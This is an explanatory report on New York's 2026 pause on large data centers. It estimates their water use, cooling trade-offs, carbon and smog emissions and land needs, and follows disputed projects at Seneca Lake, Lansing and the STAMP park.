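But AEP Ohio paused the agreements that create the costs, whereas Hochul paused environmental permits. A developer that needs no DEC permit, or whose application was complete before July 14, can still sign a connection agreement on the old terms. FERC has also told NYISO to preserve existing commercial arrangements as far as possible, so an agreement signed in 2026 might be exempt from stricter rules adopted later. The PSC could address the costs more directly by requiring a minimum bill and collateral in every new agreement with a large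 data center until its final rules are ready.

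## Would data centers deplete New York's water?

Water was the natural resource Hochul named at the signing. New York as a whole has far more water than data centers are likely to use up, but a single site that cools its computers by evaporation could overload a small town's waterworks or draw down a small aquifer. Judging that risk requires comparing the most water a site needs in a day with what the local source and treatment plant can spare in a dry summer, because statewide totals and yearly averages don't show local or seasonal shortages.

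### How data centers get rid of heat

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes up to three loops that move heat out of a data center. In the first, air or liquid carries heat away from the servers. In the second, chilled water carries it to a refrigeration machine called a chiller. The last loop releases the heat outdoors, and the equipment in that loop mostly determines how much water the site needs.

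Many data centers release their heat through a cooling tower, which sprays warm water into moving air so that some of it evaporates. Minerals build up in the water that remains, so operators regularly drain part of it, usually to a sewer. An evaporative system therefore takes in more water than it evaporates.

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over pipes of warm liquid, and nothing evaporates. The pipes need water when the operator first fills them and again after an occasional flush.

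A once-through system pumps water from a lake or river, passes it through a heat exchanger and returns it warmer. It consumes almost none of the water, but a site would have to withdraw about 55 million gallons a day to carry off 50 MW of heat while warming the water by 9°F.

Developers often describe a project as "closed-loop", but the term reveals little about its water use. The liquid around the servers may circulate in a sealed loop while a cooling tower outside evaporates water all day. Bill Roege, president of the Seneca Lake Pure Waters Association, told local residents that a car's coolant also stays in a closed system, but the car still needs a radiator, according to *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026). It is more useful to ask a developer what equipment releases the heat outdoors and whether it ever sprays water.

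### Why saving water can cost electricity

A rule requiring dry cooling would protect water but make the power shortage worse. Evaporation removes heat with little electricity. A dry cooler can't cool its liquid below the temperature of the outside air, so in warm weather many sites also have to run chillers, which use a lot of power. If dry cooling raised demand by 10 percent on a hot afternoon, the 1,700 MW of new data centers that NYISO expects by 2036 would draw another 170 MW, about 40 percent of the grid's 417 MW margin for summer 2026.

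Newer AI equipment may remove most of this conflict. Some of it can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C (113°F), and Masanet estimates that a dry cooler could then work without a chiller until the outside air reached 40°C (104°F). New York seldom gets that hot. Servers that rely on cooler air would still need chillers in summer.

### What a 50 MW site would use

Analysts measure a data center's water use in liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity. An industry average of 1.8 liters appears in Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, a study led from Cornell University. At that rate, a 50 MW site at full load would use

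50,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 1.8 liters = 788 million liters a year,

or about 570,000 gallons a day.

Basic physics gives a similar answer. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site cooled entirely by evaporation would need about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, plus the water it drained. For New York, 1.8 liters is probably too high as a yearly average, because cold air can do much of the cooling for many months. The calculation also applies the rate to all 50 MW, although the standard measure counts only the computers' electricity. If a fifth of the power went to cooling and other overheads, the total would fall to about 457,000 gallons a day.

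*Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023) uses a lower figure, an American average of 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour, which works out to 174,000 gallons a day.

For closed-loop cooling with dry coolers, Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data center takes 468,000 to 1.5 million liters. A 50 MW site would need half that, or roughly 60,000 to 200,000 gallons. The loop needs this fill only once, and even the larger amount is about a third of what the evaporative site uses in a day. Other loops would add to the fill, and staff and any humidifiers would also use some water.

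| Cooling of a 50 MW site at full load | Water use | What happens to the water |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, 1.8 liters per kWh | 570,000 gallons a day | Most evaporates |
| American average, 0.55 liters per kWh | 174,000 gallons a day | Much evaporates |
| Closed loop with dry coolers | 60,000 to 200,000 gallons once, then very little | Stays in the pipes |
| Once-through, warming the water by 9°F | 55 million gallons a day | Nearly all returns, warmer |

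Some dry coolers spray water on hot days, so their yearly averages understate their use on those days, when neighbors are also watering their lawns. If a 50 MW site evaporated water at the 1.8-liter rate in only the hottest 5 percent of hours, it would average 29,000 gallons a day over the year, but it would use 285,000 gallons on a day when the sprays ran for 12 hours.

### Compared with towns and other industries

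The average American home uses 138 gallons a day indoors, according to a figure Masanet cites. The evaporative site would therefore use as much water as 4,100 homes, or a town of about 10,000 people. The closed-loop site's initial fill would take no more water than four homes use in a year.

The evaporative site uses a lot of water, but not an unusual amount for an industrial user. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission regulates water in a region that includes much of New York's Southern Tier. According to its *Water Use and Data Centers* (2025), food plants and similar facilities use hundreds of thousands of gallons a day, golf courses and snowmaking use tens to hundreds of thousands, and power plants use up to tens of millions.

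A much higher figure is also common. According to the commission's *Conserving Our Water Resources While Advancing the Technology of Tomorrow*, one data center can use more than 5 million gallons a day. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, a site would have to draw about 440 MW to use that much, nearly nine times the order's threshold. Applying this figure to every data center the order covers would greatly exaggerate their water use.

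Data centers could not come close to exhausting New York's water supply. New Yorkers withdraw several billion gallons a day, mostly to cool power plants. Against a cautious round figure of 5 billion, one 50 MW site cooled by evaporation would add about 0.01 percent. The 1,700 MW that NYISO expects would add 19 million gallons a day, or 0.4 percent. If developers built all 12 gigawatts requested and cooled every site by evaporation, they would need 137 million gallons a day, less than 3 percent. These percentages understate data centers' share of the water that people consume, because power plants return most of what they withdraw.

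### The water used at power plants

Steam power plants also need water for cooling, and reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to evaporation. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* puts the average water use of American electricity generation at 3.14 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, powering a 50 MW site at full load would use another million gallons a day, more than the site would use for its own cooling.

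The water used at power plants matters for a data center's total footprint, but it is a mistake to add it to the demand on the host town's supply, because the plants may be a hundred miles away and draw from other rivers. Water use at power plants also does little to weaken the case for dry cooling. If dry cooling used 10 percent more electricity, power plants would use about 0.3 liters more water for each kilowatt-hour, while the data center would save up to 1.8 liters on site.

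Any such estimate for New York is uncertain because the state gets about a fifth of its electricity from hydropower. Masanet shows that estimates of the water consumed by American hydropower can be 84 liters per kilowatt-hour or 4.3, depending on how analysts count evaporation from reservoirs. They get the higher number by assigning all of a reservoir's evaporation to electricity. They get the lower one by subtracting the evaporation that would have occurred without the dam and dividing the rest among all the reservoir's uses, such as irrigation and flood control. The higher number would be especially misleading for New York because most of its hydropower comes from the Niagara and St. Lawrence rivers, where the water passes through the turbines and flows on.

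### How New York ranks

Xiao and colleagues projected how many AI servers companies would install in the United States from 2024 to 2030, assigned them to states based on companies' current location choices, and estimated the water used in each state to cool the servers and generate their electricity. The national total was 731 million to 1,125 million cubic meters a year, 71 percent of it for electricity.

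The study recommends Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota as the best locations for both water and carbon. New York is not one of them, but it is also not among the ten states with the worst water scarcity, which are all in the West. Wind and sunshine probably explain its absence from the recommended four more than water does, since the study gives heavy weight to untapped renewable energy. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Data Centers Map Their (Massive) Footprint*, the researchers regard New York as a low-carbon option where water-efficient cooling is key.

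State rankings like this one deserve some caution. Montana is both one of the four recommended states and one of the ten with severe water scarcity, so the ranking depends on how the researchers weighed one resource against another. Masanet found that differences in study design alone could change an estimate of American data centers' water use by a factor of about 24.

The study's finding about location is more useful than its ranking. Putting AI servers in the best places cut their water footprint by 52 percent, while putting them in the worst more than quadrupled it. Better cooling and other efficiency measures cut the footprint by about 32 percent. Fengqi You, who led the research, says in Inside Climate News' *'It's Not Too Late'* that Northern Virginia lacks the energy and water to support the industry's growth sustainably, and that companies should look elsewhere for new projects.

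One argument against keeping data centers out of New York is that they could be built in drier places instead. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* puts on-site cooling in Arizona at 1.63 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, three times the American average. A pause that sent a project from Lake Ontario to the Arizona desert would protect New York's water by using water from a place with much less to spare.

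### How a wet state can run short locally

Ren (2026) told Vermont legislators in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* that data centers mostly get their cooling water from public water systems. The limit may therefore be the capacity of a town's treatment plant rather than the amount of water in its lake. For example, a plant might be able to produce 2 million gallons a day in a town where residents use 1.2 million on an average day and 1.7 million on the hottest. On an average day, the town has 800,000 gallons to spare, enough for a 50 MW data center with evaporative cooling, which uses an average of 570,000 gallons a day. On the hottest day, the town has only 300,000 gallons to spare, and the data center needs more than its average.

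The town could enlarge its plant at the developer's expense. The developer could also build storage tanks and fill them at night, or use dry cooling. The site would strain the system but not deplete the lake, and residents could bear the cost if the town negotiates poorly.

Google's data centers in The Dalles, a small city in dry eastern Oregon, consumed about 550 million gallons of water in 2025, nearly 40 percent of the city's total consumption, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data* (2026). *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, reports that Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used about 1.3 billion gallons of drinking water in 2024. By contrast, WHYY's *How much water do data centers use?* gives a maximum of 20 million gallons a year for a data center proposed in Delaware City. It is hard to estimate a New York project's water needs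 from these totals without knowing each site's size and cooling method.

A data center could deplete a small aquifer. If rain and snow add 10 inches of water a year to an aquifer, each square mile receives about 174 million gallons. The evaporative site would use 208 million gallons a year, as much as 1.2 square miles receive. In a valley aquifer covering five square miles, that is nearly a quarter of the yearly supply. If farms, homes and businesses already pumped 80 percent, total pumping would exceed the supply and the water level would drop year after year. Nearby streams, which groundwater feeds in dry weather, could shrink before the wells failed.

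Drought makes both problems worse. Streams and small reservoirs run low in the same hot weeks when evaporative cooling needs the most water, so a project that looks safe in an average year may not be safe in a dry one. Developers in New York can usually avoid this by drawing from a large lake or using dry coolers, so the risk comes from poor siting and design.

### Greenidge and Seneca Lake

The most disputed case in New York is the Greenidge power plant in Dresden, on the western shore of Seneca Lake. The 107 MW gas-fired plant draws lake water for once-through cooling, and its owner began using some of the electricity to mine bitcoin in 2019. Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* (2025) quotes Yvonne Taylor of the campaign group Seneca Lake Guardian, who says the lake supplies drinking water to more than 100,000 people.

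DEC's *Permit Under the Environmental Conservation Law* (2017) allowed the plant to withdraw up to 139,248,000 gallons a day. A separate permit lets it discharge 134 million gallons a day into the Keuka Outlet, a stream that runs into the lake, according to a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System.

Critics and news reports often cite the 139 million gallons, but the plant's pumps can't move that much. ASA Analysis & Communication's *Greenidge Generating Facility Technology Installation & Operation Plan* (2020), a consultant's report for the company, gives the combined capacity of the three pumps as 68,000 gallons a minute, or 98 million a day. For most of the year the plant uses only two, which deliver up to 88 million gallons a day. Greenidge fitted those two with variable-speed drives in 2019, so actual withdrawals may be lower. Even so, at full output the plant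 pumps about 144 liters for every kilowatt-hour it generates, 80 times the 1.8 liters a data center uses in the evaporative example.

Nearly all of that water returns to Seneca Lake, so Greenidge isn't depleting it; the dispute is about heat and fish. Intake pipes can trap fish and suck in eggs and larvae, and DEC required the company to cut the number sucked in by at least 85 percent. The consultant's plan combined slower pumping with fine metal screens, which had achieved a 77 percent reduction in a trial. The deadline was September 30, 2022. That August, Greenidge was still applying for permits to install the screens, according to Treichler Law Office's *Water Use Issues at Greenidge Generating Station*.

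Greenidge played down the heat in a 2021 response to questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren. It calculated that its permitted daily discharge was 0.003 percent of the lake's 4.2 trillion gallons, or a teaspoon in a full bathtub. But the plant can discharge that much every day, which adds up to more than 1 percent of the lake in a year. Greenidge also treated the heat as if it spread through the whole lake at once, but the warm water enters through a stream and reaches the shore first.

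Greenidge told Warren that the water left about 9 degrees warmer on average than it came in. CITY Magazine's *Mining for digital gold* cites state records of discharges as hot as 108°F. A 2022 study of the discharge, which Treichler Law Office quotes, found that it met most of the relevant temperature criteria throughout the year but did not always meet "some criteria."

Local campaigners suspect that the plant's warm water promotes harmful algal blooms. Taylor told CITY Magazine that the lake's northwest quadrant, where the plant is, had the most blooms one summer. Warm water favors the bacteria that cause them, but so do phosphorus from farms and septic systems, calm weather and shallow bays. Blooms also occur in Finger Lakes that have no power plant. A stronger test would compare blooms at different distances from the discharge, in weeks when the plant ran and weeks when it didn't.

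A federal judge dismissed campaigners' lawsuit over the plant's discharge permit, but Finger Lakes Daily News quotes an Earthjustice attorney who still believed Greenidge was violating the Clean Water Act.

Greenidge's owner renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power in July 2026 and wants to run AI servers at the site. *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* (Mantius, 2026) reports that the company requested a total of 260 MW from the grid and has approval for 60 MW. Its November plan was for a 14 MW facility, well below the order's threshold. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that DEC would not say whether the larger request fell under the moratorium, but said it had received no new application for the change of use.

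Greenidge is weak evidence about data center cooling, because the power plant causes the withdrawals and the heat. Bitcoin mining was still a reason to run the plant, since it used about 64 percent of the plant's electricity in the year to November 2021. If Vulcan bought power from the grid and ran the plant less, withdrawals from Seneca Lake could fall even as computing grew. The company has said its power plant operations will not change.

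### DEC's withdrawal rules

Under state environmental regulations (6 NYCRR Part 601), anyone with equipment that can withdraw 100,000 gallons a day or more from a lake, river or aquifer generally needs a DEC permit. DEC considers whether the source can supply the water, whether the applicant could conserve more, and whether the withdrawal would do significant harm, alone or combined with others. Part 602 covers wells on Long Island, where most communities depend on groundwater. Its threshold is lower, at a pumping capacity of 45 gallons a minute, or about 65,000 gallons a day.

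A data center with evaporative cooling uses 100,000 gallons of water a day at about 9 MW if it needs 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, and at about 29 MW if it needs 0.55. Any site over the order's threshold that cooled this way and pumped its own water would therefore need a permit even without Hochul's order. New York's rules are stricter than those of some other Great Lakes states. Indiana's requirements for withdrawals from Lake Michigan start at 5 million gallons a day, according to the Great Lakes-St. Lawrence Regional Body.

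Data centers are most likely to buy their water from a town, and the rules have a gap for these purchases. The town withdraws the water, so it holds the permit. If it has unused capacity under that permit, it may be able to supply a large data center without a new DEC decision on the withdrawal. Part 601 also sets its threshold by how much water a user can withdraw rather than how much it consumes, although an evaporative site that consumes 570,000 gallons a day can do more harm to a small river than a once-through site that returns several million.

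The Susquehanna River Basin Commission already applies a stricter test in its basin. It regulates withdrawals of 100,000 gallons a day or more and consumption of 20,000 gallons a day or more, including water from public supplies. A 50 MW data center with evaporative cooling near Binghamton would consume 28 times the second threshold, so it would need the commission's approval even if it bought all its water from the city. DEC could apply a similar test across the state.

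DEC has until July 14, 2027 to finish reviewing these rules. The review also covers reporting requirements and guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig. The order calls for recommendations, so any change to Parts 601 and 602 would still require formal rulemaking.

According to *Seneca Lake Pure Waters urges stronger scrutiny of data centers' effects* (2026), the draft scope of the wider environmental review includes water, groundwater, plants and animals, and the Seneca Lake Pure Waters Association has asked the state to add wastewater, lake temperatures and fish. The association also wants the Department of Environmental Conservation to play a larger part. That makes sense because the Department of Public Service, which is writing the review, has little experience with lakes.

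## Air pollution, emissions and land

A large data center can pollute the air in three ways. Power plants burn more gas to supply it, its diesel generators run during tests and outages, and its developer may build a gas plant on the site. Hochul's order cites air quality and the state's clean energy targets, although the phrase "deplete our natural resources" doesn't literally describe air pollution. The likely increase in carbon dioxide is large for New York, but many of the projects would emit more in another state. The risk to neighbors depends mostly on what developers use for backup power and whether they generate their own electricity.

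### Carbon dioxide from the grid

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates two emission rates for each region of the grid. The average rate covers all the electricity generated in the region. The non-baseload rate gives most weight to plants whose output rises and falls with demand. The non-baseload rate is better for estimating the emissions from a new data center's electricity use, because nuclear plants and Niagara's turbines already produce about as much as they can, and gas plants usually supply the additional electricity when demand grows.

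EPA's *eGRID Summary Tables 2023* (2025) puts the non-baseload rate upstate at 909.3 pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh. For a 50 MW site at full load, that comes to

438,000 MWh × 909.3 pounds ÷ 2,000 = 199,000 tons a year,

or roughly what 39,000 cars emit. The table gives both rates for each part of the state.

| Location of a 50 MW site | Average rate (pounds per MWh) | Non-baseload rate (pounds per MWh) | Tons a year at the average rate | Tons a year at the non-baseload rate |
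|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstate | 242 | 909 | 53,000 | 199,000 |
| New York City and Westchester | 865 | 977 | 189,000 | 214,000 |
| Long Island | 1,181 | 1,316 | 259,000 | 288,000 |

The choice of rate matters most upstate, where nuclear and hydropower supplied 65 percent of generation in 2023. A developer who used the average rate there would understate a project's likely emissions by a factor of almost four. In New York City and Westchester, gas supplied 98 percent of generation, so the two rates are nearly the same. Emissions would be a fifth lower than the table shows if a site averaged 80 percent of its rated power, while losses in the wires would add about 4 percent.

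If the 1,700 MW of data centers that NYISO expects by 2036 used 12 million MWh a year, they would add about 5.4 million tons of emissions at the upstate non-baseload rate. New York's power plants emitted about 28.7 million tons in 2023, so emissions would rise 19 percent, while electricity use would rise only 8 percent. New wind and solar farms could make the increase smaller by 2036, and plant owners could make it larger by keeping old plants open longer.

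The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative may offset part of the increase. It limits total carbon dioxide emissions from power plants in its member states, so if New York's plants need more permits, the permit price rises and owners of other plants have a reason to cut emissions.

Keeping a data center out of New York could also increase emissions if it is built on a dirtier grid instead. In the grid region that includes most of Ohio, the non-baseload emissions rate is 1,757 pounds per MWh, partly because plants there still burn coal. The same 50 MW site would add about 385,000 tons a year there, nearly twice as much as upstate. The climate argument for a pause is therefore weak unless the project would move to a cleaner grid or not be built at all.

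### Smog on the hottest days

Power plants also emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and, in sunlight, help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Nitrogen oxides do the most harm when plants emit them near people on hot, still days, so yearly averages are a poor guide to their effects. A ton of carbon dioxide, by contrast, has the same effect on the climate wherever and whenever a plant emits it.

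NYISO analyzed the heatwave of June 23–25, 2025, when New York City's power plants emitted 102 tons of nitrogen oxides. Old gas turbines generated about 2.5 percent of the plants' electricity but caused 28 percent of those emissions. Replacing the old turbines' and steam plants' output with power from newer gas plants would have cut the total by 87 to 89 percent. NYISO uses this result to argue for modernizing gas plants, and its comparison doesn't include batteries.

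Data centers could make it harder to close these old plants. A data center in the city would add directly to the demand the plants serve. One upstate would affect the plants only when the power lines had room to carry more electricity south, because it would then use power that could have gone to the city.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes* cites an estimate that air pollution from American data centers caused $5 billion in health damage in 2023 and could cause up to $20 billion a year by 2030. New York's share of that damage is probably smaller than its share of data centers, because the state's power plants burn no coal and upstate non-baseload plants emit sulfur dioxide at about a seventh of the national rate per MWh. But pollution in a crowded city reaches more people, so the lower rate doesn't guarantee less damage everywhere.

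### Diesel backup generators

Diesel generators emit far more nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour than the grid does. Federal standards let large emergency generators emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour, most of it nitrogen oxides. That is about 14 pounds per megawatt-hour, compared with roughly 0.4 pounds of nitrogen oxides for non-baseload plants upstate.

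In normal use, the generators run too little to emit much. Twenty hours a year of testing at full load would produce at most 7 tons at a 50 MW site, and most tests use less than full load. But a site that also ran them for 100 hours a year to relieve the grid when demand is high could emit 35 tons. Power plants would emit only about 90 tons to supply the site for a whole year, spread over a much larger area.

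The diesel emissions would also come on the hottest afternoons, when ozone is already high. A data center that paused some of its computing or used batteries would relieve the grid without this pollution. Modern exhaust controls can cut a generator's nitrogen oxide emissions by about 90 percent. State rules that reward data centers for reducing their demand could therefore specify how they do it.

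### Gas plants on the site

Hochul's policy that data centers should pay more or supply their own power is meant to protect ratepayers from higher bills, but it could conflict with her aim of protecting the environment. Data centers that supply their own power might burn gas, a familiar way to provide power around the clock. Ratepayers might then avoid the cost of a new power plant, but the host town would have the plant and its pollution nearby.

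*The Power Behind AI*, by the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, counts at least 74 gas plants that developers plan to dedicate to data centers across the country. The plants would generate 143 gigawatts and emit 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The group also tallied 44,281 tons of nitrogen oxides and 32,684 tons of fine particles, which can trigger heart and asthma attacks.

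Scaled down to 50 MW, those totals come to about 230,000 tons of greenhouse gases, 15 tons of nitrogen oxides and 11 tons of fine particles a year. A typical on-site plant would therefore do slightly more harm to the climate than upstate grid power. Because new plants have better pollution controls, it would emit much less nitrogen oxide than the grid plants it replaced, but people living nearby would be exposed to more of it.

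Temporary gas turbines at one large AI data center in Memphis could emit up to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which notes that they had not gone through a complete permitting process. Permits can prevent emissions like these, and New York has shown that it will refuse them, as it did for the Newburgh gas plant in 2021.

The two aims conflict less if the state requires the power to be clean. Solar panels and batteries wouldn't produce fumes in the host town, but supplying a data center through a week of winter clouds would take a great many of them. New nuclear plants are years away. Gas may also be slow, since the backlog for gas turbines stretches to 2032 (Udinmwen, 2026, *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030*).

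A data center with its own power plant might also avoid some state scrutiny. The environmental review grew out of a proceeding on grid connections, and the Sierra Club wants regulators to study on-site generation too, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026).

### The Sierra Club's national estimates

In November 2026 the Sierra Club estimated that emissions from American power generation could reach 2.3 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2030, the level of 2011. Sierra Club's *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution* divides the increase from data centers into three parts:

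| Source of power | Added carbon dioxide a year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 170 million tons | Utility forecasts and planned gas plants, less new clean power |
| The 12 on-site gas projects with the highest emissions | Nearly 180 million tons | Permit applications |
| Other on-site gas projects | 331 million tons | The Environmental Integrity Project's database |

For utilities, the group counted 351 gigawatts of gas plants planned or under construction and assumed that 40 percent of their power would go to data centers. It calls that assumption conservative but acknowledges that utility forecasts can include speculative projects, duplicate requests and demand from other industries, and that more clean power would change the result.

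Three-quarters of the increase comes from on-site plants, and that part of the estimate looks too high. The 12 largest projects total about 45 gigawatts. If they ran at full power all year, 180 million tons would equal about 910 pounds per MWh, a normal rate for a gas plant. The estimate therefore implies that they run almost nonstop. But a data center that makes its own power needs spare turbines in case others fail, so some of the capacity would usually be idle. The turbine backlog also makes it unlikely that developers could finish every plant by 2030.

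The three parts add up to about 680 million tons, which implies an increase of more than 40 percent from the current level. A headline estimate in Fortune (2026) put the increase from data centers' gas plants at 20 percent. Both figures are national and neither is a forecast for New York, but they show what can happen where a state makes it easy to build gas plants on site. Two plants planned in West Texas for Amazon and Microsoft could emit up to 45 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year, Fortune reports, about 70 percent more carbon dioxide than all of New York's power plants emitted in 2023.

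### The October 28 conference

The main public discussion of how New York would power its data centers took place at the PSC's technical conference on October 28, 2026. DPS will use what it learned there in its February white paper, according to Barclay Damon.

Earthjustice, an environmental law group, said presenters assumed that fossil fuels would power new data centers until 2035–2040 and failed to examine the full range of renewable energy, storage and policy changes that could replace those fuels. On November 16, less than three months before the white paper's deadline, it filed a motion asking the PSC for another conference on whether and how renewable energy could power the data centers.

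This is an advocate's account, written to support a motion. In its announcement, Earthjustice doesn't name the presenters or say whether they predicted or recommended using gas. Advocates have also made the state's review sound narrower than it is. The draft scope includes air quality and public health, as *New York data center review will examine utility costs* reported, but in readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), a release about a rally outside the conference, advocates said it looked only at the grid's ability to handle data centers.

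But the assumption Earthjustice describes is plausible, because NYISO holds a similar view. Its 2026 annual report called for more renewable energy but also for near-term investment in efficient gas plants, and described nuclear power as a longer-term solution. A second conference could examine whether wind, solar and batteries could meet a data center's demand sooner, and at what cost.

### The climate law

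New York's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 set limits on the state's greenhouse gas emissions. The 2026 budget weakened the law. *Budget adds funds for environmental work, along with climate law delay* (Tullis and Hughes, 2026) reports that the state pushed back the 2030 target and now has to meet it only to the "maximum extent feasible and cost-effective."

The new wording gives the state more room to approve data centers that raise emissions, because officials can argue that avoiding the increase would cost too much. The day before she signed the order, Hochul defended her climate record by citing solar power, a major transmission line and plans for nuclear power to help reach net-zero emissions by 2050 (Colman, 2026, *NY governor*).

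The 2019 act still matters to the rules for data centers. Best Law Firms' *NYPSC Institutes Proceeding on Large-Load Interconnection Reform* lists consistency with the act among the aims of the Energize NY proceeding. The act also called for emission-free electricity by 2040, and Earthjustice was still citing its zero-emission targets in November 2026. If the state enforced the 2040 deadline, a gas plant that opened in 2030 could run for only ten years, though such plants often last 30 or more. Its owner would have to recover the cost three times as fast or count on the state to relax the deadline.

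The Legislature's moratorium bill is more specific and sets a 2030 deadline for its one-third renewable requirement (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*). Meeting this requirement could cut the carbon dioxide added by a 50 MW upstate site from 199,000 tons a year to about 133,000, but only if the renewable power purchases led to new wind or solar farms. Buying power from an existing dam would not reduce emissions.

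### Farmland and habitat

Data centers themselves would take up little of New York's land. The two West Texas sites cover 8,000 and 2,000 acres and together would have more than 10 gigawatts of generation, or roughly one acre per megawatt. Land is cheap there, so developers in New York would probably use less per megawatt. Even at the Texas rate, the 1,700 MW that NYISO expects would need about 1,700 acres, and all 12 gigawatts of requests would need about 12,000. New York has about 6.5 million acres of farmland.

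Supplying the data centers with solar power would take far more land. A megawatt of panels in New York produces around 1,300 MWh a year and covers about six acres, so matching the yearly electricity use of one 50 MW site would take about 2,000 acres. Many solar farms are built on farmland, so a rule to protect the air could increase demand for that land.

A data center's location matters more for habitat than its acreage. A 50-acre project on an old industrial site may do almost no damage, while one that fills a wetland or splits a forest can harm wildlife well beyond the site. DEC can protect certain wetlands through its permits, but whether a cornfield becomes a data center is mostly up to the town's zoning board.

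## What uncertainty means for residents and host towns

Hochul's third reason for the moratorium was that data centers create uncertainty for New Yorkers. In December 2026, more than a year after two of the state's most disputed proposals appeared, nearby residents still didn't know whether either developer would build. The state has since given towns some help with bargaining, but the order also made some residents and town boards less sure what would happen next.

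Residents can be unsure about several things:

- whether a proposed data center will come, and how big it will be
- what it will do to noise, water and property values
- what the town will gain in jobs, taxes and payments
- who has the power to decide

Answering one of these questions may reveal little about the others. For example, a developer can say exactly how much tax it would pay on a project and then never build it. Any large development involves some uncertainty, and the state can reduce only part of it. The state can set a noise standard, but it can't tell a town whether demand for AI computing will last.

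### TeraWulf at Lansing

TeraWulf, a company that started in bitcoin mining, wants to build a data center at a closed coal-fired power plant on Cayuga Lake. It has an 80-year lease on 183 acres in Lansing, a town of 11,000 just north of Ithaca, according to Inside Climate News' *A Data Center Could Be Coming to an Upstate New York Town*.

TeraWulf changed the design while the town was reviewing it. An earlier plan had four buildings in two phases. *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company proposed one building of about 332,000 square feet, which it says is 42 percent smaller. The change would reduce excavation, but the company still plans for about 300 MW, so the site would need as much electricity and give off as much heat as before. TeraWulf says a closed-loop, air-cooled system would take no lake water for routine cooling.

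The town's position has been just as hard to predict. In November 2025 the Town Board dropped a proposed moratorium on most large developments without discussion, according to the Cornell Daily Sun's *Lansing board withdraws ordinance that would have stalled TeraWulf data center* (2025). A month later the zoning board ruled 3–2 that a data center was "general processing", a use the town already allowed in that district. Two environmental groups sued to overturn the ruling (*Groups sue Lansing zoning board over data center ruling*, 2026), and a judge let the case go ahead, according to 607NewsNow.

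At a September 2026 meeting, Lansing's Town Board asked its attorney to draft a data center ban. Hochul's order was the immediate reason for the meeting, according to *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026). The order paused state permits but not the town's review, so Lansing risked spending money on a review that new state rules could make obsolete.

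*Lansing could ban data centers tonight after packed public hearing* (2026) reports that the Planning Board took no side on the ban. The Town Board voted 3–2 for the ban on November 18. The two members who voted no preferred a temporary pause and more work on regulations, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026).

In early December, after the vote, Lansing residents still didn't know whether their town had banned data centers, because it was unclear whether TeraWulf's protest against the zoning change qualified. Under state law, if the owners of at least 20 percent of the affected land sign a protest, a zoning change needs the votes of three-quarters of the board, which in Lansing means four of five members. TeraWulf said it had signatures representing nearly a third of the town's land.

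TeraWulf has also taken Lansing to court, alleging that the town responded inadequately to public records requests and that communications on a private email list broke the open meetings law (*TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests*, 2026). The company has separately threatened to sue over the ban.

The order probably holds up the project's state permits. The site is six times the order's threshold. Its environmental review is unfinished, and TeraWulf doesn't expect to submit updated plans and studies until February 2027, so DEC probably didn't have a complete application in July 2026. But the order would not stop the project if it needed only registrations or coverage under general permits. In readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), supporters of the ban say it is unclear whether the order affects the project.

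### Stream at the STAMP industrial park

Stream U.S. Data Centers has proposed a larger project in the town of Alabama, in rural Genesee County. The site is in the Science and Technology Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), which covers about 1,250 acres and borders the territory of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation.

The project has more than doubled in size since the Genesee County Economic Development Center (GCEDC), the county agency building the park, approved its first version in March 2025. Video News Service's *GENESEE COUNTY/GCEDC Board approves $6.3 billion Data Center in Alabama* (2025) gives the agency's figures for that version. Native News Online reports that the Nation and the Sierra Club sued, arguing that the agency had awarded $472 million in subsidies without a full environmental review.

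In late December 2025, Stream applied for a 500 MW complex instead. By February it was asking for $801 million in tax incentives, according to *Update on STAMP Data Center* (Ciurczak, 2026), an article by an officer of the Sierra Club's Niagara group. The request had reached $1.4 billion by the time of a public hearing in March, according to *Hearing on incentives for massive data center at STAMP shows strong opposition* (Rivers, 2026). *Public comments on STREAM US Data Centers STAMP data center complex*, a campaign page by NY Renews, puts it at $1.46 billion.

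*Stream Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County* (Rivers, 2026) is the source for the project's promised revenue, and Food & Water Watch is the source for its cost.

| | First version, March 2025 | Larger version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $6.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Floor area | 900,000 square feet | 2.2 million square feet |
| Permanent jobs | 122 | 125 |
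| Public incentives | $472 million | $801 million in February, $1.46 billion by March |
| Incentives per permanent job | $3.9 million | $6.4 million, then $11.7 million |
| Promised local revenue | $218.4 million | $285 million over 30 years, plus a share of about $18 million a year in sales tax |

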